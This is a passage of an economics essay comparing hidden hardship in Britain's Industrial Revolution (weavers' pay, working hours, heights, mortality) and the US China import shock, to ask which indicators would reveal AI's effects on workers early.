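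The estimated labor share also depends on how wages and output are adjusted for prices. Allen estimates that the share fell from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 49 percent in 1840, while Crafts estimates that it rose from the same starting figure to 59.2 percent. Suppose a worker earns £50 for producing cloth worth £100. New machinery then lets her produce 11 percent more cloth, and its price falls by 10 percent. If she still earns £50, her share is still half. But if her rent and food cost the same as before, her real wage is unchanged while her real output is up 11 percent, and dividing her real wage by her real output wrongly gives a share of 45 percent.

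Crafts argues that something like this happened in Britain, where the price of exports such as cotton textiles fell quickly. Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker rose by 44 percent. Workers' pay rose by 40 percent measured against the prices of what the country produced, but by only 27 percent against the prices of what workers bought. A government watching the labor share would have seen no problem, although living standards were lagging behind output.

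Allen reports that his labor share also falls in current prices, from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841, so he and Crafts also disagree about the size of the economy. Crafts's series is the better guide because he had newer annual estimates of GDP. He agrees that the profit share rose, from 17 percent in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, but finds that it rose at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22 to 8.5 percent.

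AI could create the same gap between the two measures of pay. If office workers produce services that become nearly free but spend their pay on housing and food, their share of national income could hold steady while their pay buys less.

### The weavers

The clearest losers were hand-loom weavers. Spinning machines had made yarn plentiful while people still wove it by hand, so weavers' pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Then power looms spread, and by 1830 weavers' pay had fallen back to 75 pence.

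Pay data from 1805 would have shown handloom weavers among the main winners from mechanization. Employment data would have looked good for even longer. Britain had 37,000 handloom weavers in 1780 and 240,000 in 1820, 15 years after their pay peaked, but only 43,000 in 1850.

Weavers were paid by the piece, so their pay could fall as soon as merchants offered less for the cloth, before the number of weavers fell. Employers of salaried workers today can stop hiring long before they cut pay, so harm seems likely to appear in employment first. Translators who charge by the word are more like the weavers, and their rates might fall before their numbers do.

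The weavers' loss would barely have shown in the national average wage. They made up about 4 percent of the workforce in 1820. If their pay at its peak had equaled the average wage, its fall of nearly three quarters would have lowered the average by only about 3 percent.

### Longer hours

Voth (2001), in *The Longest Years*, estimated working hours from court records. Witnesses often told the court what they had been doing at the time of the crime, which makes their accounts an early form of experience sampling. If 45 percent of witnesses were at work during the 16 waking hours of the day, the average working day was 7.2 hours. Voth also gave more weight to times of day with few reported crimes.

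His estimate of men's average working year rose from 2,576 hours in 1760 to 3,328 in 1800 and 3,356 in 1830. Given the margin of error, the increase from 1760 to 1830 could be as small as 138 hours or as large as 1,422. The northern part of the sample has only 28 witnesses for 1830.

Consumption per person grew by 0.38 percent a year between 1760 and 1831, or about 31 percent in total. After Voth subtracts the value of leisure lost to longer working hours, growth falls to 0.04 or 0.05 percent a year, or 3 or 4 percent in total.

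Most of the increase in hours came before 1800, when the real wage was still growing by 0.39 percent a year in Allen's figures. Over 40 years, the wage grew by 17 percent and the working year by 29 percent. If the wage series includes what people earned in the extra hours, their real hourly pay fell by nearly 10 percent. Some historians think families chose to work more to buy new goods, in which case part of the increase in hours was not a harm.

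### Height and early death

Adult height partly reflects food, illness and work in childhood, so it can reveal hardship that wages don't show. In *Optimists or pessimists*, Cinnirella (2008) infers that nutrition in Britain declined substantially from 1740 to 1865, with a partial recovery only among people born between 1805 and 1814. *Health, Height and Welfare* instead finds that men's height rose slowly until the first quarter of the 19th century, fell in the second quarter, and rose again from the 1850s. *Height, Weight, and Body Mass of the British Population Since 1820* confirms the mid-century fall and finds that weight fell too.

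Much of this evidence comes from soldiers, which is a serious weakness. If civilian jobs pay better, tall and healthy men may stop enlisting, making the average recruit shorter while the population gets richer. *Height and health in late eighteenth-century England* (Jaadla, Shaw-Taylor and Davenport, 2020) compares older military recruits with men in an unusual Dorset record from 1798–99 that wasn't limited to soldiers. The two groups had very similar average heights, which supports using army records for that date but can't show whether the later fall was real.

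Comparing social classes at one time avoids part of the problem. Blum and McLaughlin (2019), in *Living standards and inequality in the Industrial Revolution*, cite an estimate that upper-class English boys were 22 centimeters taller than poor boys at age 16. They also cite findings that rising incomes between 1770 and 1850 did not lead people to eat more, which would be odd if poor families had become much better off.

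Deaths were the first of these measures to appear in national statistics, because civil registration began in 1837. The Peel Web reproduces figures from 1842 that put the average age at death at 17 for laborers in Manchester and 39 for laborers in Rutland, a rural county. Such figures exaggerate the difference in health because industrial towns had younger populations. With a larger share of children, a town would have had a lower average age at death even if its residents had been as healthy as country people of the same age.

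*Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (Davenport 2020) disputes the claim that industrial towns suffered a mortality crisis. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney had estimated that life expectancy in large towns was only 29 to 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s. They based the 1830s figure on Glasgow alone and the 1840s figure on Liverpool and Manchester. Davenport finds that deaths among children aged one to four rose from about 1830 in both the towns and the countryside, and attributes much of the rise to a deadlier form of scarlet fever. *Nineteenth-century mortality trends* (Davenport 2021), a reply to Szreter and Mooney, uses their method and still finds no dramatic fall in urban life expectancy.

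Life expectancy would also have been falsely reassuring earlier on. Between about 1760 and 1820, working hours lengthened and real wages stalled, but life expectancy rose, partly because smallpox inoculation and vaccination saved many lives.

| Measure | What happened | When the evidence appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Men's working hours | Up about 30% from 1760 to 1830, almost all by 1800 | 2001 |
| Handloom weavers' pay | Down 73% from 1805 to 1830 | Wage history published in 1910 |
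| Average real wage | Up between 12% and 47% from 1780 to 1840 | Rival estimates, still appearing in 2019 |
| Labor share | Down 7 points or up 3 points from 1800 to 1840 | 2009 and 2020 |
| Adult height | Down for people born in the second quarter of the 19th century | Late 20th century |
| Deaths of young children | Up from about 1830 | Registered from 1837, causes still in dispute in 2021 |

Working hours seem to have changed first, but nobody had a national estimate until 170 years after the period ended. Weavers knew their own pay at once, so a record of what merchants paid for cloth would have been the best early warning, without requiring a price index.

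### American imports from China

Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, describes a second pause in real wage growth in Britain and the United States, where average real wages have been flat and wage inequality has risen since 1970. Trade is one proposed cause, and economists have studied the effects of Chinese imports in unusual detail.

*The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared American commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people both live and work. Zones that began with more of the industries in which China's exports later grew were more exposed to competition. Imports could also rise because American factories were failing, so the study used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries to isolate the effect of China's rise.

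Between 1990 and 2007, competition from Chinese imports led to higher unemployment, lower wages and fewer people working or looking for work in the areas exposed to it. Government payments for unemployment, disability, retirement and health care also rose there. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2012 working paper) conservatively attributes a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment to the imports.

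*The China shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2016) found that wages and labor force participation stayed low for at least ten years in places exposed to Chinese import competition, although many economists had expected workers to move to other places or industries. It also found that other industries had not yet created enough jobs to make up for the losses, and that exposed workers changed jobs more often and earned less over their lives.

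Autor, Dorn and Hanson's *When Work Disappears* (2019) found that where imports reduced young men's earnings relative to women's, marriages and births fell, more children grew up in poor single-parent homes, and more men died early. Pierce and Schott's *Trade Liberalization and Mortality* (2020) found more suicides and related deaths in counties more exposed to import competition, especially among white men, but fewer fatal heart attacks. A total death rate could hide part of this harm because it combines causes of death that moved in opposite directions.

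### Thin gains and concentrated losses

Shoppers gained at the same time. Jaravel and Sager's *What are the Price Effects of Trade* estimates that consumer prices fell by 1.91 percent for each percentage point of market share that China gained in an American market, mainly because domestic producers cut their profit margins. Prices fell more for goods that poorer households buy. In a VoxEU article, Jaravel and Sager estimate that the average household had gained $1,500 a year in purchasing power by 2007.

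They also estimate that lower prices created $411,464 in consumer surplus for each job that imports displaced, with a range from $288,147 to $477,555. They suggest that the gains might be large enough to compensate the people who lost. At $1,500 per household, $411,464 is the combined gain of about 274 households.

Another estimate is much smaller. According to the Independent Institute, Bai and Stumpner found that prices of traded consumer goods fell 0.19 percentage points a year, which benefited all income groups about equally. Over seven years, that is about 1.3 percent, or about $200 for a household that spends $15,000 a year on such goods.

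Even the larger gain would not make up for the losses in a badly hit place. Suppose a commuting zone has 100,000 households, and lower prices save each one $1,500 a year, or $150 million in total. That gain disappears if average household income falls by 3 percent from $50,000, or if 3,750 households each lose a $40,000 job and find no other income. In a later paper, Autor, Hanson and Dorn conclude that average real income fell in a substantial fraction of commuting zones, even using generous estimates of consumers' gains.

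National indicators would have given little warning. National unemployment was low in 2006, and falling prices benefited most families. Local employment would have shown the harm best, but only once someone had broken the figures down by place. The 2012 paper appeared five years after its data ended and about two decades after imports began to rise.

Benefit claims could have given an earlier warning, because governments record them as they pay them. A rise in disability and unemployment claims in a few dozen counties, while the national figures looked normal, would have led analysts to ask what those counties had in common. But claims also depend on eligibility rules, so stricter rules could hide job losses.

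### Long-run gains

Some economists see both episodes as successes. Econlib describes the debate over Britain as being about when, not whether, living standards rose. Crafts points out that population growth tripled, from 0.36 percent a year before 1770 to 1.13 percent in the next 50 years. Judging by earlier centuries, such growth should have cut real wages by about 25 percent by 1820, but his preferred real-wage series rose by about 12 percent, which he considers a good outcome.

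This argument is right about the average, and comparing pay only with its past level can understate what a technology contributed. But many of the weavers died before wages began growing quickly after 1840. Similarly, most of the American consumers who gained $1,500 were not the factory workers who lost their jobs, and nothing required the winners to compensate those workers.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

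Local comparisons may work poorly for AI. Only some American towns depended on industries that competed with China, but nearly every town has accountants, clerks and customer service workers. If exposure to AI varied half as much between places, researchers would need four times as many places to estimate its effect as precisely, and the China studies already use all 722 commuting zones.

A comparison between places, like one between occupations, misses any loss that the places share. Economists already face this problem with trade. Ugolini and Verma (2025) trace how Chinese competition in one commuting zone affects suppliers and competitors in other zones, which a simple comparison treats as unaffected.

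AI could also distribute gains and losses differently than Chinese imports did. Those imports gave many people a small gain and a few people a large loss, so the median household would have appeared unharmed. In the ten-household economy, most households lose pay, so the median wage shows the loss immediately. If AI first harms workers in a few occupations and later most office workers, analysts would need occupational data at the start, and the median would become useful only later.

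Prices could fall much further with cheap AI labor than they did with Chinese imports. In the ten-household economy, each worker saves $9,500 a year on services, over six times what Jaravel and Sager estimate for the average household. Savings that large make the choice of price index more important than it was for Chinese imports, when most reasonable methods would have shown a modest gain. They also raise the chance that some people who lose pay are better off overall.

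Crafts rejects the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for a sudden technological shock, because productivity grew slowly before 1830 and steam power had almost no effect on it until then. Even the weavers' pay took 25 years to fall back to its 1770 level. If AI lowered an occupation's pay as far in two years, surveys that take 18 months or more to appear would not show most of the loss until after it had happened. Payroll records, benefit claims and freelancers' rates could show it within months.

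The recovery after 1840 may not be a reliable guide either. In Allen's account, wages caught up because people still had to run the machines, so each worker became more valuable as owners built more machines. In Restrepo's limiting case, where computers can do a worker's whole job, adding more computers would not make workers more valuable.
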